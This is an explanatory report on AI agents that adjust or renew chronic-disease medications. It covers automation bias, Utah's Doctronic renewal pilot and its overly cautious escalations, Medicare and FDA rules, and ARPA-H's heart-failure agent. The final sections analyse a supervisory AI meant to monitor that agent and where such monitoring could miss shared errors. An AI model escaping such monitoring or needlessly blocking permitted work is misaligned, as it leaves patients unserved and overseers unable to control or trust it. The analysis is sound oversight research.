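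The seven less experienced doctors' polyp detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was no different from the starting rate. AI therefore helped while it was in use but brought no measurable lasting improvement, although the doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience by then. Some did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and without a group that trained conventionally, nobody can say whether AI held them back.

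Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Trainees may well learn what growths look like from software that points them out, but they learn much less about how to choose a dose from seeing the one an agent has chosen.

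The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use these models may lose the habit of forming their own hypotheses. The papers it cites for this are mostly opinion pieces and surveys, but the concern is reasonable. A young doctor whose clinic leaves routine titration to an agent would see mainly difficult cases, without first having handled a few hundred easy ones.

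### Patients who no longer dose by hand

In *Some Multidimensional Unintended Consequences of Telehealth Utilization*, Alami, Gagnon and Fortin (2019) reviewed their evaluations of ten telehealth projects in Quebec between 1993 and 2015. One effect they observed was clinicians' and patients' growing dependence on the technology, which they link to alert fatigue, anxiety and stress. They also warn that easy access to distant specialists could erode rural clinicians' expertise, though they did not observe this. The analysis is qualitative, and most of the projects connected clinicians with one another or with shared records. Only one project is described as telemonitoring, so the analysis offers little evidence about today's pumps and sensors.

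A person can depend on a pump every day without losing the skill to manage when she doesn't have it. How much practice she gets varies with the device. Users of most hybrid pumps still estimate carbohydrate several times a day, but iLet users do not. An iLet user who had to go back to injections would need to work out how much carbohydrate was in her dinner and how much insulin to take for it, and she may not have done either for years.

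Automation could weaken or preserve patients' ability to recognise low glucose. Someone who eats whenever the predicted-low alarm sounds will seldom feel the shaking and sweating that warn of a real low, and may be slow to recognise them when an alarm fails. But frequent lows dull these symptoms, so a pump that prevents lows may help preserve them.

Patients need their own skills most when an insulin pump fails. Pumps contain only rapid-acting insulin, so a patient with type 1 diabetes has almost no insulin left in her body a few hours after delivery stops. She has to notice the failure, find a pen or syringe and choose a dose. Suppose her written plan, now two years old, calls for 24 units of long-acting insulin a day. Since then she has lost weight, and the pump has gradually cut her background insulin to 16 units a day. If she follows the plan, she will take 50% more than she needs. She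 could make this mistake without having forgotten anything, because nobody updated the plan when the pump changed her dose.

These examples are inferred from how the devices work and don't show how often patients lose such skills. A clinic can check its own patients' skills by asking long-time pump users to calculate the insulin dose for a meal and explain what they would do if the pump stopped at midnight.

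### Skills that people can afford to lose

Therapeutic inertia is common and many clinicians seldom titrate doses, so an agent that makes them slightly worse at titration may still leave patients better off. The average effect also depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose that wrong advice lowers the share of correct decisions by 12 points, as in the selective prediction study, and that good advice raises it by 5. Clinicians would then do better with the advice if it was wrong less than 29% of the time. But an average can hide a few very dangerous doses, so a clinic would need to know which mistakes the agent makes as well as how many.

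For patients, relief from constant decisions is a benefit in itself. Without automation, people with type 1 diabetes have to think about insulin at every meal and often in between, every day for life. It would be unreasonable to make them keep doing this just to stay in practice.

Van de Sande and colleagues compare the change to calculators and autopilot, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation fails or misleads them. This seems right, and it helps separate the skills people can safely lose from those they need to keep. A doctor doesn't need to calculate a three-day average of glucose readings by hand, but she does need to notice that the patient has started glipizide and the dosing rule no longer fits. A pump user can forget how to correct a slightly high reading but still needs to know how to recognise ketoacidosis.

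Clinicians may learn to judge exceptions by handling routine cases. If so, a clinic that hands the routine cases to an AI agent can't expect its clinicians to keep that judgement. Doctors in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI agents that prescribe, had a related worry that clinics might lose track of patients' follow-up.

### Which remedies have evidence

A clinician who writes down a dose before seeing the agent's proposal has something to compare it with. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on AI-assisted decisions which found that deciding first reduces over-reliance. The intensive care doctors in the study by Festor and colleagues all decided first, which may be one reason they did well, but the study had no group that saw the AI's dose first. The doctors still changed their prescriptions for 46% of patients after seeing the recommendation, so deciding first did not stop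 the AI from influencing them.

Having doctors decide before they see the agent's proposal also makes their agreement with it more informative. When they have already seen the proposal, a high rate of agreement could mean either good software or automation bias, and the same goes for the physician agreement in Utah's pilot. Deciding first takes as long as doing the work without the agent, so a clinic could reasonably reserve it for a random sample of cases and for large dose changes.

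Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the software off, either in ordinary practice or in simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees in another letter printed with theirs. The idea is sensible, but the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell in those examinations. If the fall was real, alternating between work with and without AI did not prevent it. Practice with feedback might work better, and it would be easy to provide for titration. A doctor could adjust doses for ten past patients, then see what the specialist did and what happened next.

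The trials used planted errors to measure automation bias, but did not test whether regular exposure to such errors corrects it. Planted errors are therefore a surer tool for testing reviewers than for training them. A clinic could add invented patients with unsafe dose proposals to the review queue and count how many its staff catch, provided that no real patient could ever receive those doses. It would need many such cases, because a reviewer who catches 17 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere between about 62% and 97%.

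An explanation helps when it makes the advice easy to check, but otherwise it can make bad advice more convincing. In the mock ward, doctors looked at the screen for longer when the dose was unsafe, but they spent no extra time on the explanations and did not go back to the patient's chart to see what was wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several explanation formats with radiologists. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of that study, reports that step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. For insulin, a good explanation would show the three readings, their average and the rule that turns them into a dose, because a nurse can check those in seconds.

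**Warnings and doubt.** *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased system in experiments with an invented diagnostic task. General caution is probably too weak on its own, since the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 doctors, in which three of six recommendations again contained errors. Half of the doctors saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

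The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. Researchers had also inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may spot inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves.

Software can also withhold a prediction that is doubtful. In the selective prediction study, this reduced the overall damage from wrong predictions, but clinicians missed more cases that needed treatment. The increase appeared only among clinicians new to AI, who may have taken the missing prediction as reassurance. An agent that withholds a dose proposal should therefore report that it has done so and that a person needs to decide.

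Patients need a backup plan for when the pump stops dosing, as the iLet eventually does if it gets no glucose readings. A useful plan includes the current doses of long-acting and mealtime insulin, instructions on when to test for ketoacidosis and whom to call, and unexpired supplies. Because the pump keeps adjusting its doses, the clinic should update the doses in the plan from the pump's records at every visit. It should also have the patient go through the switch to injections while someone is there to correct any mistakes.

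## Utah's renewal pilot and Medicare's ACCESS model

Clinics can adopt remedies like these on their own, but regulators decide how much evidence software needs before it may treat patients. Two American programmes allow software to be used in chronic care while that evidence is still being gathered. Utah's pilot lets an AI agent help renew prescriptions. Under the ACCESS model, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays organisations for improving the health of patients with chronic conditions, often with the help of apps and sensors.

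### What Utah lets Doctronic do

Doctronic is a telehealth company with a free health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more.

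A patient who wants a renewal first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is still working. If her answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* lists the launch price as $4 per renewal.

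The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, many of them for the conditions that monitoring agents follow. It includes the heart failure diuretic furosemide, the diabetes drugs metformin, glipizide and empagliflozin, and the anticoagulant apixaban. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables, so Doctronic can't renew insulin. Doctronic also can't start a drug or change a dose.

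Keeping a dose the same is also a clinical decision, so the ban on dose changes doesn't necessarily make Doctronic safer than UpDoc. A woman with heart failure who has gained 3 kg of fluid may need more furosemide, and a 90-day renewal at the old dose could delay that increase. Doctronic should pass her to a doctor if she mentions swollen ankles, but the renewal process doesn't include a reading from her scale.

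### From full review to spot checks

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. In every phase, the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a human doctor.

Some news reports describe the phases differently from the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would require far more checking, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample as early as the second phase, which would require far less. The agreement is the safer source, although the director of the state's AI office can amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

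The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it moves on, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. One measure is the share of requests that the AI approves. A high share would be convenient for patients, but it wouldn't show that the AI is safe, since software that approved every request would score 100%.

Doctronic has moved toward fully automated renewals more slowly than it hoped. In July 2026 it expected to make the change soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, doctors were still approving every renewal, as Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports. For now, Doctronic works like an agent that makes proposals to a clinician.

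### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The table gives the percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* as numbers per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | Renewal was appropriate | About 65 |
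| | More information needed, such as a lab result | 6 or 7 |
| Escalated to a doctor (28) | Escalation was appropriate | About 19 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | About 9 |

The 6 or 7 cases matter most because in the later phases those patients would get their drugs before any doctor reviewed the request. A second doctor reviewed these cases and thought the first had been too strict in most of them. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors supported the AI in 97% of its recommendations, which leaves about two per 100 requests where neither doctor did.

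The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so this review could raise the rate but not lower it. If the second doctor had also reviewed the 65 renewals that the first endorsed, he or she might have found some that the first should have questioned.

The reviewers' task was to review a recommendation the AI had already made, so they almost certainly knew its answer before giving their own, and some of the agreement may be automation bias. They also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reading the file would not know that a patient on apixaban had hit her head. The state's AI office has since begun an independent review, which will be more useful if its doctors decide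 before seeing the AI's answer and can question some of the patients themselves.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the AI and the doctors made the same choices. To find out whether renewals cause harm, someone has to follow the patients. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who bleeds after a renewal will go to a hospital, which has no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

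About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded its disagreements with doctors as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. This is mildly reassuring, but if, for example, doctors had authorised 200 renewals by then and none had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.5%.

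The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of that measurement for later phases. When Doctronic applied, its evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a poor test for renewals, which depend on how a patient has changed over months or years.

The nine needless escalations are a smaller problem. They take up some of a doctor's time and may delay a patient's tablets. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would save time but would probably also let through more cases that need a lab test. The state's AI office says it is in no rush to reduce overcaution, which is sensible.

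Spot checks will make such changes harder to judge. At the rates in the table, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would have supported. Reviewing 5% to 10% of renewals would catch one or two of these, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. They added that patients who renew without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

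The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The doctor's review is a good reason not to stop the pilot immediately, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later stage, when the software renews a drug without a doctor's prior approval.

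The state made a better argument on 6 May in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctors' offices often handle renewals in batches, with little review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and stopping a drug for lack of a prescription can be dangerous. Doctronic should therefore be compared with the renewals patients actually get, which are often worse than the careful reassessment the board describes.

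The memorandum also concedes to the board that an emergency doctor who lacks a patient's records can at least examine her, whereas a chatbot cannot. It accepts that missing records matter most in chronic disease, where the right dose depends on how kidney function, blood pressure and other measurements have changed. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or provide a free telehealth visit. It decided instead that Doctronic should offer both and record why patients decline, because a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

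One of the office's reasons, that the permitted list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, is weak. The list attached to the agreement includes levothyroxine, furosemide and spironolactone, for which doctors regularly order blood tests. The memorandum also proposes that patients have current test results on file before Doctronic renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, and a recent blood test before it renews the diuretic chlorthalidone. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. These are good proposals, but they would be unnecessary if the list were as cautious as the office claims.

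Relations have improved since then. The office has set up a joint working group with the board, and the state has dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Another company, Nolla Health, met the board before the state approved its app, which prescribes acne creams, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Meeting the board before approval makes more sense, and it would have been more valuable for a pilot that covers anticoagulants than for one that covers creams.

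### Liability and scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argues in a commentary quoted by TechTarget that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue. But the state has promised not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a clinician whose name goes on a renewal but who has no contact with the patient. A patient who sued could still struggle to show which person or company owed her a doctor's duty of care.

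Doctronic's terms of service made this harder by denying that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship, disclaiming liability for malpractice and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. These terms are hard to reconcile with the company's malpractice insurance, which Becker's Hospital Review reports holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. In its May memorandum, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It should also reconsider a waiver that frees the software from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic has to log the AI's decisions for reviewers, but an injured patient would need those records too.

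Mello also worries about scope creep, in which a company makes large changes to a tool after it has been adopted and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add GLP-1 drugs and other injectables once the system has proved safe, and the company's original proposal mentions managing chronic conditions as a future use. Since the state can amend the plan in writing, Doctronic could take these steps without a new agreement. A simple protection would be to start each new class of drug in the first phase, in which doctors review every renewal before it goes out.

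Utah can waive only its own laws. The FDA is responsible for software that directly affects treatment, and Doctronic's executives would not tell reporters whether they had sought its permission. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. As a result, Doctronic can recommend renewals of about 190 drugs with no known federal review, whereas UpDoc needed federal clearance to adjust insulin within a doctor's plan.

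Utah has also approved a pilot in which August AI will refill medicines for people with long-term conditions. The company will need regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's separate agreement with Legion Health requires the software to hand a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects pregnancy, signs of mania, suicidal thoughts or severe side effects.

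### How ACCESS pays for results

Medicare usually pays for remote monitoring based on activity, such as the days a device sends data and the minutes staff spend on it, whether or not the patient gets better. ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which began in July 2026, pays for outcomes instead. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing it in four clinical areas: earlier-stage heart, kidney and metabolic disease; later-stage heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression and anxiety.

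Before the launch, CMS announced how much it would pay an organisation per patient per year.

| Clinical area | First year | Follow-on year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage, such as high blood pressure or prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Later stage, such as diabetes or established heart disease | $420 | $210 |
| Muscle and joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 |

An organisation earns the full amount only if enough of its patients meet their health targets, such as lower blood pressure. The threshold starts at 50%.

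These payments are small for a service that employs staff. Suppose a nurse costs $120,000 a year with overheads and works 1,800 hours. If an organisation spends half of its $420 per patient on nursing, each nurse has to look after about 570 patients and has about 16 minutes a month for each. Three five-minute alerts would use nearly all of that time. In a follow-on year, the same share of the payment would buy 8 minutes a month.

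The German heart failure centre had nine full-time daytime staff for roughly 160 patients. At $420 each, those patients would bring in $67,200 a year, less than a typical American nurse's salary. The comparison is harsh because most people in ACCESS are less ill than the German patients were. Still, ACCESS could not fund the kind of service that has the best trial evidence for heart failure.

The payments therefore strongly reward automation. An organisation with good software could make money where one that relies on phone calls would lose it. It would also have a reason to cut false alerts, since it pays for nurse time it can't bill for, and to correct therapeutic inertia, because a patient whose prescription never changes is unlikely to reach the target. Both incentives would be an improvement on those created by paying by the minute.

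An organisation can also cut its alert burden by setting alert limits so wide that it misses patients who are getting worse. Missing them may cost it very little if their blood pressure still counts as controlled. Once half of its patients have met their targets, it earns nothing more for helping the others, who are likely to include the sickest and the hardest to reach. It could also do well financially by enrolling people who are only slightly off target.

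Some patients would improve without help, as the control group did in the trial of Tandem's insulin pump. When a target is set as an improvement on the patient's own starting value, Medicare will pay for some of this improvement as if the software had caused it. CMS could estimate the amount by comparing the patients with similar people outside ACCESS. It should also count hospital admissions and episodes of low glucose, because an organisation paid to lower HbA1c could otherwise benefit from raising insulin doses too aggressively.

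### TEMPO and enforcement discretion

Some companies that want to join ACCESS have devices that the FDA has not authorised for the purpose. The FDA set up a pilot for them, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). A manufacturer in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, which is known as enforcement discretion. In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs in ordinary use and reports them to the agency.

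Under enforcement discretion, the FDA holds off on enforcing a requirement without approving the device or finding it safe and effective, and it can start enforcing the requirement again. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is similar. The state also holds off on enforcing its rules, and it gets regular reports in exchange.

On 22 July 2026 the FDA (2026) announced Dexcom as the first participant, with its Glucose Health Program. The product lets patients and their clinicians track glucose and nutrition, and offers tailored guidance and what the FDA calls "AI insights". It is intended to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and possibly to lower HbA1c in people with prediabetes. Unlike Dexcom's Smart Basal, it does not recommend insulin doses, so an error is less likely to cause immediate harm, which makes it a sensible place to start. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers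 in each of the four clinical areas, and a riskier product would be a harder test of the arrangement.

The data may be less informative than the FDA hopes. A manufacturer can take part in ACCESS itself. Medicare then pays it when patients improve, while it reports to the FDA on whether its device improves them. Data from ordinary use also usually lack a comparison group. The reports could still reveal common problems, such as patients who stop wearing the sensor, but they are much less likely to establish whether the device works.

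### Which software the FDA regulates

Since 2016, American law has exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to a health professional and shows their basis, so that the professional can check them and doesn't have to rely on the software. It does not cover software that advises patients or analyses medical images or signals such as a CGM trace.

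In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. It had previously held that exempt software should offer a clinician several options. It now intends to use enforcement discretion when software offers only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This will help developers of simple prescribing tools but makes little difference to the insulin apps. MODI, for example, fails two of the conditions because it uses CGM readings and sends doses to patients. An agent that sends urgent alerts would probably fail too, because a nurse who must act within minutes has little time to check its reasoning.

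By the same logic, Doctronic has a stronger claim to exemption while doctors review every renewal than it will have later. In the third phase, most recommendations would go to the pharmacy without a professional seeing them first, and federal review would be most useful then.

The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. A wearable that estimates blood pressure or another body measurement without piercing the skin can now more easily count as a wellness product, which the agency does not review, if the company doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment. This is reasonable for people who want to track their own fitness. But if someone connects the wearable to an agent that manages her blood pressure drugs, the agent would be making medical decisions from readings that nobody has validated for that purpose. A clinic should therefore check the regulatory status of both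 the agent and every sensor that feeds it.

Neither document settles how to regulate language models. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in 2026. The agency uses such papers to collect comments, and they impose no duties, so a product like UpDoc still goes through the same clearance process as software without a language model.

### The EU and the UK

European Union law has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that an independent certifying body must assess before sale, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An insulin-dosing app would need this assessment even if a doctor approved every dose. The EU's AI Act is due to add duties for many of these products. The European approach gives patients more protection at the start, but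 certification is slow and costly, and it doesn't by itself produce evidence about how a product performs in ordinary care.

In the United Kingdom, only qualified professionals can prescribe, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical software. The agency's AI Airlock programme lets companies test AI devices under its supervision. This approach is closer to Utah's than anything in EU law, but joining the programme does not authorise a company to sell its device or excuse it from the usual requirements.

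## ADVOCATE: a heart failure agent and an agent to supervise it

ADVOCATE, a research programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to build an agent that can change a heart failure patient's prescriptions without waiting for a doctor. A second agent would check the first and stop it if necessary. The first agent would have much wider powers than Doctronic, which Utah allowed to start recommending prescription renewals with no known federal review, but ADVOCATE aims to take its agent to the FDA before deploying it.

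### Aims, money and deadlines

When ARPA-H opened the programme in January 2026, it asked for software that would connect to patients' records and wearables, be available at all times, and write and modify prescriptions. The original plan covered heart attack survivors as well as people with heart failure, but a later amendment narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure, as Apadula explains in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program*. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, says the agent was limited to one condition because the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a product with a defined use.

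Two of the winning companies announced their awards on 9 September 2026, about three months after ARPA-H had planned to choose its teams. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. It estimates that a successful programme would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone, but no trial yet supports that figure.

The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), sets out 39 months of work. The dates below are counted from the September awards.

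| Months after award | Approximate date | Planned step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | June 2027 | An independent evaluator starts testing prototypes on synthetic patients |
| 12 | September 2027 | ARPA-H may drop weaker teams |
| 21 | June 2028 | The evaluator starts comparing the agents with cardiologists |
| 24 | September 2028 | Deadline for the companies' FDA submissions; ARPA-H chooses again |
| 24–39 | Up to December 2029 | Health systems run randomised trials against usual care |

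The FDA submissions are due before the large randomised trials start, so the agency may have to decide before anyone knows whether an agent prevents admissions, though it should have other evidence by then. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026) describes one company's route. Atman Health plans a shadow-mode study at a single centre, in which the software runs on real patients' data without affecting their care. At month 12 it will apply for permission to test its unauthorised device on patients. It then plans a De Novo submission, the FDA's route for new kinds of device. A De Novo applicant can't rely on equivalence to an older product the way UpDoc could with its insulin app.

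### Four drug classes and slow increases

Doctors treat heart failure with four main classes of drug, in addition to the diuretics that clear fluid.

- ACE inhibitors such as enalapril, and related drugs such as sacubitril–valsartan, relax the blood vessels. They can lower blood pressure too far, raise potassium and reduce kidney function.
- Beta blockers such as bisoprolol slow the heart and shield it from stress hormones. Starting at a high dose can make heart failure worse.
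- Spironolactone and similar drugs block a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt. They also raise potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm.
- SGLT2 inhibitors such as empagliflozin usually come in one fixed dose, so they need little titration.

Doctors start the first three classes at low doses because patients differ in how much they can tolerate. After an increase in an ACE inhibitor or spironolactone, the patient needs a blood test, typically within a week or two. Raising the doses of three drugs three times each, with one increase every two weeks, would take 18 weeks even if the patient never missed a test.

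Many patients never complete the process. DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than one in three American patients with a weakly pumping heart receive the recommended drugs. Atman Health (2026) reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in registries were on target doses of at least three drug classes. Some patients can't tolerate full doses, so the right share is well below 100%, but it is surely far above 1%.

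According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the programme also covers people whose hearts pump out a normal share of their blood but fill poorly. Most of these drugs have weaker evidence in that group, so an agent that raised every patient's doses towards the full amount would overtreat some of them.

### Working through one increase

In an invented example, a woman takes 5 mg of enalapril twice a day, along with spironolactone, and the agent is considering raising the enalapril to 10 mg twice a day. The limits are illustrative, and a clinic would set its own.

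| Check | Limit for an increase | Before | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper number) | At least 100 mmHg, with no dizziness | 114, no dizziness | 106, no dizziness |
| Potassium | No more than 5.0 mmol/L | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less | No more than 30% above her usual 1.1 mg/dL | 1.1 | 1.4, or 27% higher |

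She passes all three checks, so the dose doubles. Two weeks later her blood pressure is still acceptable and her creatinine is just within the limit, but her potassium is too high for another increase. Her plan also calls for a dose cut if potassium goes above 5.5. Hers is below that, so the agent keeps the dose the same and arranges another test within days.

It should also look for a cause. When it asks about new medicines, she mentions ibuprofen, which she bought without a prescription for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can raise potassium, reduce kidney function and make the body retain fluid. She stops taking it, and her next potassium result is 4.8. If nobody had asked, she might have ended up on a lower dose of enalapril than she could tolerate.

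Titrating these drugs is harder to automate than titrating insulin, because few patients can measure potassium at home. An agent that checks on a patient every day still has to wait for her laboratory results, and if she skips the test, it should hold the dose and remind her. A potassium of 6.5 mmol/L would need an urgent response from a clinician, regardless of what the agent was authorised to do.

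Some evidence suggests that remote titration gets more of these drugs to patients. Innovaccer, which sells the platform used, reports that the VITAL-HF trial randomised 178 patients at seven American health systems to remote titration with health coaches or to usual care. Use of recommended drugs improved significantly more in the remote group. Both groups had connected scales and blood pressure cuffs, so the devices alone can't explain the difference. This fits the explanation that doctors at the German heart failure centre gave for their results. But VITAL-HF relied on clinicians and coaches, and it was too small to detect an effect of plausible size on admissions.

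### Where each design makes the decision

Three companies are building competing versions of the agent. All three versions will talk to patients, but the companies differ in what they use to decide on drug changes.

Atman Health puts the decision in a deterministic engine outside the language model. The company says the engine holds more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, looks for reasons to withhold a drug before proposing it, and records the logic behind each recommendation. A large set of rules isn't necessarily a good one, and it may be harder to check for contradictions. With a deterministic engine, though, a cardiologist could trace a bad enalapril increase to a particular rule and correct it.

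But the language model still interprets the patient's records, so it could give the engine last year's potassium result as if it were this week's, just as UpDoc's model could pass on a misheard glucose reading.

UpDoc's new agent will also use rules written by clinicians. ARPA-H describes a system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before carrying it out. This short description is consistent with rules that calculate the dose, as in UpDoc's insulin app, or rules that only check a dose proposed by something else, possibly the language model. Rules that only check could block a dangerous increase but couldn't correct undertreatment, like the safety layer in Sarkar's insulin simulations.

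Tempus AI, which has up to $9.5 million from the programme, plans to extend its patient app, Olivia. Tempus (2026) describes continuous surveillance of health records and readings from home heart-rate monitors, and an autonomous agent that manages symptoms, medications, rehabilitation and appointments. ARPA-H adds that the system will run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. Neither explains whether fixed rules or a language model will choose the dose, which a clinic would need to know first. Tempus points to three FDA-cleared products that detect signs of heart disease in ECGs, but choosing a dose of enalapril is a different task.

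### Stanford's supervisor

ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to take over much of the checking that clinicians do now. Its call for proposals set the goal of removing the need for clinicians to approve outputs before treatment, and favoured highly automated designs. The supervisory agent will assess the risks of acting and of not acting, then let each output proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart failure agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

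Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the heart failure agent. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told reporters that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". The supervisor would address that concern only if it caught errors that the first agent could not.

Stanford University has the only contract to build a supervisory agent. Its design has three stages, each using more computing power than the last, so presumably only some cases will go through all three. ARPA-H describes the design in a single sentence, so the examples in the table are inferences from how such checks usually work.

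| Stage | Could catch | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | A dose of 100 mg in place of 10 mg, or a patient very unlike those in the test data | A mistake that the agent makes so often that it looks normal |
| Rule-based screening | Enalapril given together with sacubitril–valsartan, which can cause dangerous swelling of the throat | A problem that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee |
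| Auditing agent | A statement that kidney function is "stable" when the last test was eight months ago | A fact missing from the record, or a note that both agents misread |

The auditing agent will give a rationale for each claim it checks, so a clinician can see which claims it flags as doubtful. But if the heart failure agent wrongly leaves a dose unchanged, there may be no claim to check. Stanford could cover this with a separate trigger, for example one that fires when a patient has been below the target dose for eight weeks with no recorded reason.

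Speed is another difficulty, because ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, and a thorough audit could easily take longer. An enalapril increase can wait an hour, but advice to a patient with chest pain is urgent, so the agent may have to send it before the audit is complete.

### Errors that both agents share

ARPA-H requires the teams to develop the two agents independently, partly so that the supervisor doesn't automatically agree with the agent it checks. The rule is sensible, but it can't make the agents fully independent, because both will use records from the same health systems. ARPA-H also ruled out building new foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks, so both teams will start from existing models and might choose the same one.

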